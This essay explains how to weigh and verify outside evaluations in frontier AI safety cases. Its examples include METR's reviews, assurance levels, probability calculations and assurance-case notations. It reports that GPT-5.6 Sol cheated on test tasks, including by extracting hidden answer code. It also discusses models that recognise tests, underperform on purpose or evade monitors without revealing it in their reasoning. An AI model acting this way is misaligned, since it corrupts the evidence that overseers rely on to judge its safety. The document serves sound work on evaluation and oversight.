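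The survey's design may have biased the answers. Staff could see from its title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the most important question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic then followed up by direct message with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR classed the framing and the follow-ups as minor issues and had no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

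METR also doubted that staff can judge the effect of AI on their own work. Its randomised trial had found that experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools made them faster. Those developers overrated AI, so the same error among Anthropic's staff would have made the survey too cautious. The trial is still a good reason to distrust such answers in general, and METR especially doubted employees' estimates of what a model they had hardly used could be made to do.

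Because of these weaknesses, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion only on the basis of other evidence. METR's review has two versions, and METR recommends the original, which includes the miscount. Further checking would have taken little time, since one evaluator could read 16 questionnaires and five message threads in a day. Anthropic shared only summaries of the follow-ups, perhaps to protect employees who had answered candidly, but it could have removed their names instead.

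### Transcripts, scores and repeated tests

Most outside evidence about AI models comes from tests, whose raw data take much longer to read than those of a small survey, but an evaluator can read a sample. Suppose that the faulty tool in the hypothetical break-in test failed in only ten of the 200 attempts. A reader who opens 20 transcripts at random has about a two in three chance of seeing at least one failure, and with 60 transcripts the chance rises to 97%. Sampling works only if the set is complete, the reader chooses the sample and the fault is recognisable in a transcript. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had to point out gaps in the transcripts before they received a fuller set.

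Transcripts matter because an automatic score may not show how a model achieved it. When METR ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks in 2025, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review. In the GPT-5 evaluation, METR used an AI system to review the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating. Automated review makes it practical to examine thousands of transcripts, but someone must also check the reviewing system's accuracy.

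Re-scoring can change a result completely even if everyone agrees about what happened in the test. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules:

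| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of them robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A safety case that quotes "11 hours" without the scoring rule leaves out the most important part of the result. Anyone who re-scores outside work should receive the rule along with the data and try at least one reasonable alternative rule.

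Re-running a test protects against luck and invented results, but chance alone can make two honestly conducted runs differ. If the model's true success rate is 1.5%, a second run of 200 attempts will produce between one and six successes about nine times in ten. The person who repeats the test should decide beforehand how large a difference would count as a disagreement, because otherwise they may be tempted to accept anything that looks similar. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from single models to systems of several agents introduces many more sources of variance.

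Repeating a test may also reproduce misleading behaviour. Apollo Research (2026) warned about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use and to behave differently in each. If a deceptive model recognises the test, it may appear harmless in the original run and in every repetition. METR thought Opus 4 could have learned to recognise tests without mentioning them in its written reasoning, in which case reviewers would not find the problem in the transcripts either.

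Full replication, with a new test built to answer the same question, offers more protection because it does not share the original software or its mistakes. But it is still a test, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings in which evaluators test a model. If two evaluators build different simulated networks and get the same answer, they have shown that the answer does not depend on one simulation, but real networks may still differ from both.

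### Assurance levels

Evaluators usually combine several of these checks, so readers need a way to tell how thorough the checking was overall. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The levels describe how confident auditors can be in their conclusions about a company, favourable or not. At higher levels, auditors rely less on the company's own statements and are more likely to notice deliberate deception.

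| Level | Main evidence | What auditors still take on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests through the model's software interface, usually for a few weeks; company documents and written statements | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of direct evidence, including repeated internal tests, samples of training logs, incident records and staff interviews | The areas they sampled are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
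| AAL-3, high | Complete access to models, decisions and relevant staff over several years, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the designers of the checks | Several million dollars a year |

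An AAL-1 auditor might report that it found no evidence of a serious hacking capability in three weeks of testing. An AAL-2 auditor could report that it had reproduced the developer's own tests and confirmed that the developer followed its release procedure. AAL-2 auditors should also verify that the model they examined is the one customers get. Auditors can accept assurance checklists at AAL-1, where written statements are a normal part of the evidence, but from AAL-2 upwards they must base their conclusions mainly on what they have seen themselves.

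Brundage and colleagues emphasize what they call abstraction errors, in which someone examines one part of a company correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor may find that the flagship product has good safeguards but never learn of an internal version with wider permissions and weaker controls. Or the developer may switch on a new tool after the audit, so that a true finding no longer describes the system in use. Re-running the original test would not expose either error.

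In January 2026, the group thought AAL-1 matched the best existing practice and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and expected it to become feasible by the middle of the year. AAL-3 seemed very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with the methods then available. They call their cost figures loose estimates with very high uncertainty. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of assessment and so stand to gain from demand for it. But they also have more experience than most people with what an assessment can miss.

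METR's 2025 review of the sabotage report fits AAL-1 best, even though METR had access to unredacted documents, because so much of the review depended on Anthropic's answers. METR's weeks on site at Anthropic in autumn 2026 look closer to AAL-2, but the length of a visit is not enough to assign a level, because AAL-2 also requires auditors to repeat some of the company's tests. A safety case may well contain items checked at different levels, and its author should not apply the highest level to the whole case.

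### Access without evidence

Some critics object that letting evaluators into a company does not by itself produce evidence, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states. The cases above support this objection. METR had permission to approach Anthropic's employees but had interviewed only one when it published. It received the effective compute estimates but could not verify them. The researchers who examined OpenAI's monitoring system had deep access to its internal infrastructure but, as Reuters reported, had not verified the company's fixes. Saying that evaluators "had access" to staff, estimates or systems would be true in all three cases but would tell the reader very little. It is more useful to state what they examined, what they would have expected to find if the claim being checked were false, and whether they found it.

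Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents and will miss whatever they don't reach. He is probably right about rare or hidden faults. For example, a team that samples the disclosed training runs will not find an undisclosed one. But he is too pessimistic about common faults, which a small team can find by random sampling.

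Evaluators cannot answer some important questions without deep access. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. If a later model shows much less of this behaviour, its training may have made it safer, or may only have made it better at evading the monitors. METR considers it impossible to tell which from pre-release tests. Evaluators would have to examine the developer's internal systems over time and use more than one kind of material. To investigate incidents, METR has proposed examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

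The prospect of a check can also help, because a developer that expects follow-up questions has a reason to get its first answer right. This depends on refusals having consequences. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. In a safety case, the author would then assume that the missing material might have been unfavourable, instead of leaving the subject out.

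### When a cheap check is enough

Nobody can afford to replicate every outside result, and many aren't worth the money. The first consideration is whether the conclusion would still hold without the result. Developers often leave this unclear. METR complained that Anthropic had not explained the relative importance of its sources of evidence, and recommended spelling out which ones would change the conclusion if they were wrong. An evaluator with this information can reserve the expensive checks for those sources and just read the rest.

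The need for checking also depends on how close a result is to the point where it would change the conclusion. METR thought that Anthropic might have understated Opus 4's abilities, since an elaborate and costly setup, such as running the model 1,000 times and taking a vote, might get it to complete hour-long software tasks reliably. METR saw no need to build such a setup. Reliable performance on hour-long tasks would probably still have been far below what sabotage required, so the answer would not have changed the conclusion. By contrast, Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 against a limit of 0.6, so a small scoring error could have moved it across the limit.

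Brundage and colleagues consider lower assurance levels appropriate when a mistaken audit would do less harm, and higher ones when the developer has strong reasons to cut corners. A developer has such a reason if it needs a particular result to release a model on schedule.

Finally, the quick check must be able to catch the error most likely to matter. Suppose the developer in the break-in example can tolerate a success rate of up to 20%. Three successes in 200 attempts is 1.5%, so it hardly matters whether the testers should have counted four, and a recount is unnecessary. The faulty tool matters more, because a model that could use all its commands might have succeeded in half the attempts. An hour spent reading the transcripts would reveal the blocked commands, but only a new test with a working tool could show the true rate.

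## Weighing evidence that nobody has checked

Anyone writing a safety case has to decide how much an unchecked outside result should change people's minds. Elementary probability helps with this, and it shows that a fairly small doubt about the work matters a great deal.

### How doubt about the work limits the result

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot break into a well-defended network, and an outside evaluator reports a pass, meaning the evaluator found no such ability. The likelihood ratio of the pass is how many times more probable a pass is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the pass provides no information about the claim. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by the ratio gives the updated odds. For someone who was 80% confident in the claim, the prior odds were 4 to 1, and a ratio of 19 would raise them to 76 to 1, or 98.7% confidence.

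The calculation needs four numbers:

- q is the chance that the work is unsound, for instance because a tool was broken.
- a is the chance that sound work reports a pass when the claim is true.
- b is the chance that sound work reports a pass when the claim is false.
- c is the chance that unsound work reports a pass, whether the claim is true or false.

A pass can come from sound work or from unsound work, so its total probability is the sum of the two. If the claim is true, that sum is (1 − q)a + qc. If the claim is false, it is (1 − q)b + qc. Dividing one by the other gives:

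Likelihood ratio = [(1 − q)a + qc] / [(1 − q)b + qc]

Suppose a good test has a = 0.95 and b = 0.05, and that c = 0.9. The value of c is high because a broken tool or a short test usually makes a model look less capable than it is.

| Chance that the work is unsound (q) | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence in the claim, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 98.7% |
| 10% | 7 | 96.6% |
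| 30% | 3.1 | 92.5% |

A one in ten chance that the work is unsound cuts the ratio by more than half. Sound work rarely passes a dangerous model, so unsound work accounts for two thirds of the passes that a dangerous model gets.

A better test would not help much. Even if sound work never passed a dangerous model (b = 0), the ratio at q = 0.1 would be only 10.5. Keeping the original test and reducing q to 0.01 would raise the ratio to about 16. An evaluator with a good test should therefore probably spend any remaining money on having the work checked.

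The formula assumes that unsound work is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, which may be too generous for AI. A model skilled enough to break into networks may also be better at recognising a test and underperforming on purpose. If the chance of a spoiled test is 10% for a harmless model but 30% for a dangerous one, the ratio falls from 7 to 3.1.

The number of trials in a test also limits how far its result can shift belief, and Kaur (2026) calculates this limit in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model answers 520 harmful prompts without a harmful reply, the result favours a harm rate of one in 2,000 over one in 1,000 by a factor of only 1.3. With the same 10% doubt about the work, this factor would drop to about 1.25, so there would be little point in paying anyone to verify it. For more common harms, a test of ordinary size can be strong evidence.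 Kaur finds that 458 trials without a harmful reply are enough to favour a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of ten, and such a result would be worth checking.

### When evaluators share a fault

Now suppose a second evaluator, also with a 10% chance of unsound work, tests the same model and reports a pass. If the two evaluators' faults are independent, the ratios multiply to 49, and confidence rises from 80% to 99.5%. But suppose that a single fault, with the same 10% chance, would spoil both tests, and that both would then pass together with probability 0.9. The joint ratio is:

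[0.9 × 0.95² + 0.1 × 0.9] / [0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.9] ≈ 9.8

Confidence then reaches only 97.5%, barely better than with one evaluator. Adding more evaluators with the same weakness cannot raise the ratio above 11. A third pass would lower it slightly, to 9.6, because even a harmless model sometimes fails a sound test, so an unbroken run of passes starts to suggest the fault.

Separate evaluations of an AI model are likely to share faults because every evaluator gets the model from the same company. Two teams may both use an interface that lacks tools available to the developer's staff, and both will underestimate the model, however carefully they work. They may also rely on the same unverified statement about training. If two evaluators had accepted Anthropic's first answer to METR about training pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning, they could have made the same error, because the company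 later revised that answer.

The fault can also lie in a model that recognises tests. Kaur points out that if the model adopts one strategy for all of them, their combined evidence is limited by what that strategy reveals.

Sometimes a second source only repeats the first. A developer may quote an evaluator's finding in a system card, and a government report may then quote the system card. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, a 2026 paper, traces each report back to its original items of evidence. Under its Bayesian method, a report that only repeats old evidence leaves belief unchanged. A safety case should likewise count the system card and the government report as one item of evidence.

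Engineers faced this problem long before AI. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled an argument that a system would fail less than once in a thousand demands. The argument had two "legs", a long series of tests and a formal verification of the software against its specification. The tests relied on an oracle to decide whether each output was correct, the verification relied on the specification, and either could be wrong. Littlewood and Wright assumed that a faulty oracle or specification would always produce a pass, which amounts to setting c to 1.

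In one example, each leg of the argument alone left a doubt of 0.12 about the claim, and the two together left 0.045. Multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would have given about 0.014. In another example, the specification had a 20% chance of being wrong. With the same test results, the remaining doubt was 0.00022 if the oracle, which judges whether each test passed, was always right when the specification was wrong. If the oracle was always wrong in those cases, the doubt was 0.098, more than 400 times as large. An AI safety case could have the same weakness if two evaluators used the same scoring program or the same mistaken definition of a dangerous capability.

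Favourable evidence can reduce confidence. In one of Littlewood and Wright's cases, confidence fell from 99.6% to 66.8% after 17,921 tests without a failure, because such a long clean run could mean either that the system was very reliable or that the test oracle was missing failures. In another, testing alone raised confidence from 80% to 99.96%, but adding a successful verification lowered it to 96.7%. Littlewood and Wright doubted that real experts would hold some of the beliefs behind these figures. The milder finding about shared doubts matters more in practice because it doesn't need such unusual assumptions.

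How much this matters depends on how confident the author needs to be. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a case about AI-assisted cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. By that standard, two evaluators would be enough for one component in the example above if their faults were independent, but not if they shared a fault. The requirement may be too strict, because it treats the components as separate claims that must all hold and combines the doubts about them. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method that Barrett and colleagues used, no longer recommend these calculations for general use because the resulting confidence is low almost regardless of how the argument is built.

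### What confirmation measures add

Assessors using that method, called Assurance 2.0, establish that an argument is logically sound and deal with objections before they put a number on their confidence. They weigh the evidence itself with confirmation measures, which express how strongly a result supports a claim. One of these, named after the statistician I. J. Good, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so assessors can add the weights of independent results instead of multiplying their ratios.

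Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, explains that assessors weigh the evidence for a claim until it crosses a threshold, after which they treat the claim as a "settled fact" and reason from it logically. An unverified outside result can add to that weight, but the rest of the argument should not rely on the claim as a fact until the evidence reaches the threshold.

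Confirmation measures also separate the strength of the evidence from what the assessor believed beforehand. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example in which software that passes its tests is 99.5% likely to be correct. That confidence is high mainly because, on the example's assumptions, the software was already about 98.5% likely to be correct before testing. Correct software passes about 98.5% of the time and incorrect software about 33% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only 3. The ratio rises to about 7.5 when the assessors also require a check on the specification behind the test oracle.

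A developer is likely to start with a favourable opinion of its own model. If its safety case gives only the final confidence, readers who started with more doubt can't tell how much the outside test should move them. The author should therefore state separately how strong the test is, and explain why.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a way to combine two sources. If the sources are independent and support a claim with 95% and 90% confidence, the doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, leaving 99.5% confidence. If the assessor is only 90% confident that the sources are independent and different enough, the combined figure is multiplied by 90% and falls to 89.5%, below the 95% from the stronger source alone. If the sources are completely dependent, only the stronger one counts. Safety case authors who don't know how far two evaluators' faults overlap can calculate the result for full independence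 and for complete dependence, then see whether the difference affects their decision.

### Are the numbers invented?

Nobody has measured how often outside evaluations of AI models are unsound, so the 10% in the example is a guess. This lack of data is a serious objection to the whole approach, and Graydon and Holloway (2016) raised it for safety engineering in general. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they reviewed twelve techniques for NASA and found no trustworthy source for the numbers the techniques required. They also worried that readers would trust a figure more than an equally uncertain judgement in words.

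The two researchers constructed cases in which nine of the twelve techniques produced implausible results. In one, a safety argument covered 21 hazards, and the evidence about one of them was almost worthless. The calculated support for the safety claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, which was still high enough for the argument to be accepted under that technique. When they grouped 19 of the other hazards into one, the support fell to 0.08, although neither the system nor what anybody knew about it had changed. Under another technique, a hazard log could score very highly even if the engineer who compiled it and the engineer who verified it were both incompetent, provided that they worked independently and had attended the right training.

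Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would reject an argument with such a weak part before anyone calculated anything. They also note that words can mislead as badly as numbers, as when planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" in different ways. But they acknowledge that managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the Challenger disaster, despite engineers' concerns about the seals. They describe the probabilities in one of their own examples as "plucked from the air" and argue that the relationships between the probabilities matter more than their values.

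*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Two of them weighed the test evidence with confirmation measures. They found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, but its outputs were "not directly useful". The team withheld exact estimates because the probabilities were highly subjective and the items of evidence overlapped. Barrett and colleagues had similarly found that producing numbers was hard but that trying to could improve the case. Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce was involved in both projects, so the agreement between them is weaker support than two unconnected findings would be.

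Graydon and Holloway are right about published confidence figures. Reporting 96.6% confidence in a safety case when q is a guess implies a precision that nobody has. But the formula is still useful for finding out whether the guess matters. If q is anywhere from 5% to 20%, confidence after one pass is between 94.5% and 97.6%. If the decision requires 90%, the author doesn't need a better estimate of q. If it requires 98%, the pass isn't enough anywhere in that range, but a check that lowered q to 3% would make it enough.

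### Judging the evidence without numbers

The simplest alternative is the removal test, which means checking whether the conclusion still stands without the unverified item. If it does, a mistake in the item would do limited damage. Otherwise the conclusion depends on the item, and the author must get it checked, find other evidence or weaken the conclusion. METR came close to this in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, when it judged the report's own evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion on other grounds.

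*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a more demanding version, in an exercise that tests whether people understand a safety case. Participants must assume that a particular measurement is unreliable and say which claims become less certain, and in what order. They must then find the smallest revision that would restore support and say whether it is feasible. This is more informative than a yes or no answer, because removing an item may leave the main conclusion standing but undermine another claim, such as how long the model will remain safe.

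Authors who test a conclusion by removing one document at a time can be misled. Suppose two evaluators relied on the same statement about training. If either report is removed, the other still supports the conclusion, so neither seems essential. Yet the conclusion loses its support if the statement is false. Authors should therefore remove the statement along with everything that depends on it, which they can do if the provenance records list what each evaluator took on trust.

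The author can also assume the worst credible result. In the hypothetical break-in test from earlier, the model succeeded in three of 200 attempts. If the transcripts show that a faulty tool affected ten of the failed attempts, the author can count all ten as successes. The rate rises from 1.5% to 6.5%, well below the 20% the developer could tolerate, so the conclusion still holds. But if nobody has opened the transcripts, the tool may have affected every attempt, and the measured rate sets no useful limit on what the model can do.

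A safety case can sometimes also allow for the chance that the outside work is unsound. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the view that uncertainty is inevitable and look for deliberately cautious claims. A simple calculation in the same spirit assumes that the model always succeeds if the work is unsound. If the chance of unsound work, q, is 10% and the measured rate is otherwise correct, the chance that a given attempt succeeds is 0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 11%. This is still below 20%, but it averages over a one in ten chance that the model breaks in every time. An author who couldn't accept that possibility should not rely on the average.

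The most cautious rule is to count unverified warnings against the model but give it no credit for unverified passes. This rule is easy to apply and protects the case from false reassurance, but it gives developers a reason to commission fewer outside tests, since the results can only hurt their case. It works best where the developer cannot choose whether the tests take place. Where the developer can choose, it is probably better to give passes some credit but not let the conclusion depend on them.

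### Warnings and reassurances

The same formula can be used to judge whether an unverified warning deserves more weight than an unverified pass. The ratio for a warning is how many times more probable the warning is if the safety claim is false than if it is true. With the original numbers and completely sound work, this ratio is 19, the same as for a pass. At q = 0.1, it falls to about 16 for a warning and to 7 for a pass. The ratio falls less for a warning because unsound work rarely produces one in this example.

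This advantage depends on the kind of fault. If unsound work usually produced false alarms, with c at 0.1, the two ratios would swap. That can happen when a scoring program counts harmless behaviour as dangerous, or when a model cheats on a task and the evaluator credits it with a skill it doesn't have. The author should therefore ask which way the likely faults and the evaluator's interests would push the result before giving a warning extra weight. Warnings from an evaluator that depends on the developer's goodwill are more credible than its praise, but the opposite may be true of a rival company.

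Warnings have another advantage when harms are rare. When Kaur compares a harm rate of one in 100,000 with half that rate, a single harmful reply among 520 favours the higher rate by a factor of nearly two, while a clean result is almost no evidence for either rate. When harms are common, even a harmful reply can be reassuring. At a rate of 1%, 520 replies would include about five harmful ones on average, so seeing only one is evidence for a lower rate. But if the developer claims that a model cannot produce a certain output, one genuine example refutes the claim.

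A specific example of a failure is usually easier to check than a pass. If an evaluator reports that a particular prompt makes the model give dangerous instructions, the developer can run that prompt the same day, but it has no equally quick way to confirm that no such prompt exists. A developer therefore has a much weaker excuse for not checking a specific, reproducible warning than for not repeating a large test that found no problems.

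People also take warnings more seriously because wrongly releasing a dangerous model does more harm than wrongly delaying a safe one. That is a good reason to act on weaker evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger. Suppose a mistaken release would be 20 times as bad as a mistaken delay. The developer should then delay whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 5%. In the first example, the chance of danger after a pass is 3.4% at q = 0.1 and 7.5% at q = 0.3, so the developer should release the model in the first case and delay it in the second. Judging the strength of the evidence separately from the harm from mistakes makes it easier for a reader to accept one judgment and disagree with the other.

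Treating warnings as more urgent can introduce bias. Anthropic's survey follow-ups are an example, because they went to the people whose answers implied more risk. If a developer investigates every warning but no passing results, it will correct false alarms and keep false reassurances, so its evidence will gradually come to look better than the truth. The developer can remedy this by also checking some passing results, chosen at random or by how much the conclusion depends on them.

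## Marking unverified evidence in the argument

Suppose a developer puts a filter in front of its model to stop people from getting help with cyberattacks. An outside firm makes 1,000 attempts to get past the filter, and two succeed. The developer receives a 12-page report without transcripts and does not repeat the test. In its safety case, it claims that the filter stops at least 99% of skilled attempts at misuse, citing the firm's report as evidence.

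A reader who sees only a claim with this report underneath cannot tell whether the developer weighed the report carefully before relying on it. The argument would look the same if the developer had gone through every transcript. Safety engineers often draw their arguments as diagrams, and the common notations have symbols or labels for things the author has not shown. An author can use these to mark evidence taken on trust, although that is not their main purpose.

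### Goal Structuring Notation

In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the 1990s, claims are rectangles known as goals and items of evidence are circles known as solutions. The simplest version of the filter argument has one goal and one circle labelled "outside firm's test report". Four other elements let the author add more:

- A context states the conditions under which a goal applies, such as the version of the filter.
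- An assumption is a statement that the author relies on without arguing for it, for example that the firm counted the successful attempts correctly.
- An undeveloped goal has a hollow diamond beneath it, which means that the author has not finished the supporting argument.
- An away goal repeats a claim from another module, a self-contained part of the safety case that a different party may have written.

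Assumptions and undeveloped goals both mark claims that lack support, but only an undeveloped goal implies that someone plans to supply it. If the developer has asked the firm for its transcripts and expects to read them, the accuracy of the firm's report should be an undeveloped goal. If the firm has refused and the developer intends to go ahead anyway, it should be an assumption. Marking it as undeveloped when nobody plans to check it makes the case look like work in progress.

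An away goal is suitable when the outside party has written its own argument. The two parties can then agree on a contract, which in GSN is a record of how a goal in one module supports a goal in another. For the filter, the contract should state that the firm tested version 4 through the public interface, and that the developer is relying on the result for the same version and the same kind of access. It would also be sensible to record who must tell whom if either side finds a mistake. If an outside tester delivers only a report, as many do, an away goal would point to an argument that doesn't exist, so the author should use an ordinary solution instead.

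### A separate argument about confidence

A GSN diagram may become unreadable if it includes every doubt about a source, so users can instead put a small black square, called an assurance claim point, on a link in the diagram. The square refers the reader to a separate confidence argument about that link. Habli and colleagues put one on the link to a system's list of hazardous scenarios, because an argument that deals with each hazard in turn is only as good as the list. Their confidence argument covers how people generated, reviewed and updated the scenarios.

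In the filter case, the square belongs on the link between the test result and the firm's report. The whole argument might then look like this:

| Element | Text |
|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The filter stops at least 99% of skilled attempts to get help with a cyberattack |
| Context for Goal 1 | Filter version 4, through the public interface |
| Goal 2, supporting Goal 1 | The filter stopped 998 of the firm's 1,000 attempts |
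| Goal 3, supporting Goal 1; undeveloped | The firm's attempts were typical of skilled attackers |
| Solution for Goal 2 | The firm's 12-page report |
| Assurance claim point between Goal 2 and the report | Leads to the confidence argument |
| Top goal of the confidence argument | The report describes the test accurately |
| Solution for that goal | The firm's record on similar tests |
| Assumption in the confidence argument | The firm scored the attempts correctly. The developer has not seen the transcripts, and nobody has repeated the test |

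Most of the confidence argument can come from the provenance record. However, the most important sentence in the table is in the last row, on a page that a busy reader may never open. A black square shows that a confidence argument exists, but looks the same whether that argument is strong or nearly empty.

Authors may not need a separate confidence argument. According to *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), anyone with justified confidence in every premise and in the reasoning that joins them has justified confidence in the conclusion. On this view, "the report describes the test accurately" is another premise and belongs in the main argument. That seems right for evidence the conclusion depends on. For the many minor items in a large case, a separate confidence argument is probably better, since readers can skip it without missing anything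 that would change the conclusion.

Confidence arguments also raise the question of where to stop checking. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) records this as a barrier for practitioners, because an analyst who has assessed the confidence in a case may then wonder whether to trust the assessment. For instance, somebody should also check the firm's record on similar tests if the argument uses it as evidence. The author has to stop at some point, and an explicit assumption at least shows the reader where the checking ended.

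### From "the report states X" to "X is true"

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), the other widely used notation, has a separate shape for the argument, which sits between a claim and its support. This gives authors an obvious place to explain why a report should convince readers. Assurance 2.0, discussed earlier for its treatment of confidence, builds on CAE and is stricter about the argument step.

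Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, provide a pattern for it, which they wrote for the British defence laboratory Dstl. They divide the claim that evidence demonstrates X into two smaller claims: that the evidence purports to demonstrate X, and that the evidence is trustworthy. They also want the claim directly above an item of evidence to be an agreed fact, with any further inference set out elsewhere in the case. For the filter, this produces a chain of three claims:

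1. The firm's report states that the filter stopped 998 of 1,000 attempts.
2. The filter stopped 998 of 1,000 attempts.
3. The filter stops at least 99% of skilled attempts at misuse.

Anyone can confirm the first claim by opening the report. The second follows only if the report is trustworthy, and the third only if the firm's attempts were typical of skilled attackers. Splitting the argument this way is more useful than linking the report directly to the top claim because it separates two kinds of failure. The step from the first claim to the second fails if the firm was dishonest or careless, and the step from the second to the third fails if its testers were inexperienced, even if the firm was honest. Checking the transcripts would help with both steps, but recounting the successes would help only with the first.

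Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that authors break "trustworthy" down into attributes such as consistent, traceable and reliable, and demonstrate these through good process, competent people, configuration management and security. All of these describe how the producer worked. The list does not include a check by anyone else, so an author could complete it without mentioning that the developer did not repeat the test. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes with a similar approach, does include provenance alongside relevance when it examines how evidence enters the argument.

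If one firm supplied many of the reports in a case, the author can use the template to argue for the firm's trustworthiness once, in a separate top-level claim. This avoids repetition and shows how much of the case depends on the firm. A single claim would be a poor choice if the firm did some of the work under different terms, as METR did for Anthropic in 2026.

### Open doubts and accepted doubts

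A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a claim, an inference or an item of evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a customer's transcript showing an easy way past the filter. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim without showing that it is false. The lack of any check on the firm's test is an undercutting defeater, and an author can attach it to the step between the first and second claims in the chain.

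Their own example of an undercutting defeater is a test oracle that engineers had validated extensively, but on the previous version of the system. The requirements had since changed a little. The evidence sounded strong, but without more information about the changes, it didn't show that the oracle would give correct results under the new requirements. An outside test of version 3 of the filter could be equally uninformative about version 4 if the developer had changed the parts that mattered.

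Barrett and colleagues explain that an author using Assurance 2.0 must deal with every defeater before finishing a case, by defeating it, mitigating it or accepting it as a residual doubt. The developer could defeat the doubt about the filter test by obtaining the transcripts and finding that the firm scored them correctly. It could mitigate the doubt by adding a second safeguard, so that less depends on the filter. It could also accept the doubt, but Bloomfield and Rushby require the author to examine it first and make a conscious decision about it. On their account, a case with remaining doubts can justify belief only if the author knows what the doubts are and no credible one would change the conclusion.

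This last option is easy to abuse. Barrett and colleagues worked through an example claim that incident monitoring detects all new kinds of cyberattack within a day. They supposed that the only remaining doubt was a minor one about how quickly the monitoring worked. Following the method, they set that doubt aside and weighed only the evidence that the monitoring could detect attacks at all. This may be reasonable for a small doubt about timing, but it would be a mistake for the filter test, because a doubt about whether the firm did the work properly affects everything in the report. If the author accepts that doubt and then weighs the report as though somebody had checked it, the doubt has no effect on the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues say that when a significant doubt cannot be removed or reduced, the case has failed to establish its top claim.

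For unfinished cases, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a claim such as "something missing here" to any step that does not yet follow. The claim makes the step formally complete but has no supporting evidence, so it reminds everyone of the gap. An AI developer that commissions an outside test could similarly add the claim "someone other than the firm has checked the result". If nobody has checked it by release, the author will have to deliberately delete the claim or explain why the case can do without it.

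### Labels that software can search

A large safety case may have hundreds of claims, and few people will look through all of them for ovals and diamonds. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a specification from the standards consortium Object Management Group, defines a common data format for safety cases. Every claim in it has a status. "Asserted" is the default, and three others are useful for outside evidence:

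- "Assumed" means that the author takes the claim to be true without supporting it.
- "Needs support" means that the claim still requires evidence or argument.
- "As cited" means that the claim comes from elsewhere and takes its status from the original.

The last of these could keep a claim from losing its qualifications when somebody copies it into another report, as often happens with ordinary documents. If the firm assumes in its own argument that its testers are skilled, the developer's copy of that claim should also count as assumed. SACM also has a status for defeated claims, and it can store information about the people and activities behind an item of evidence.

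The table shows how an author could record the same four facts in each system.

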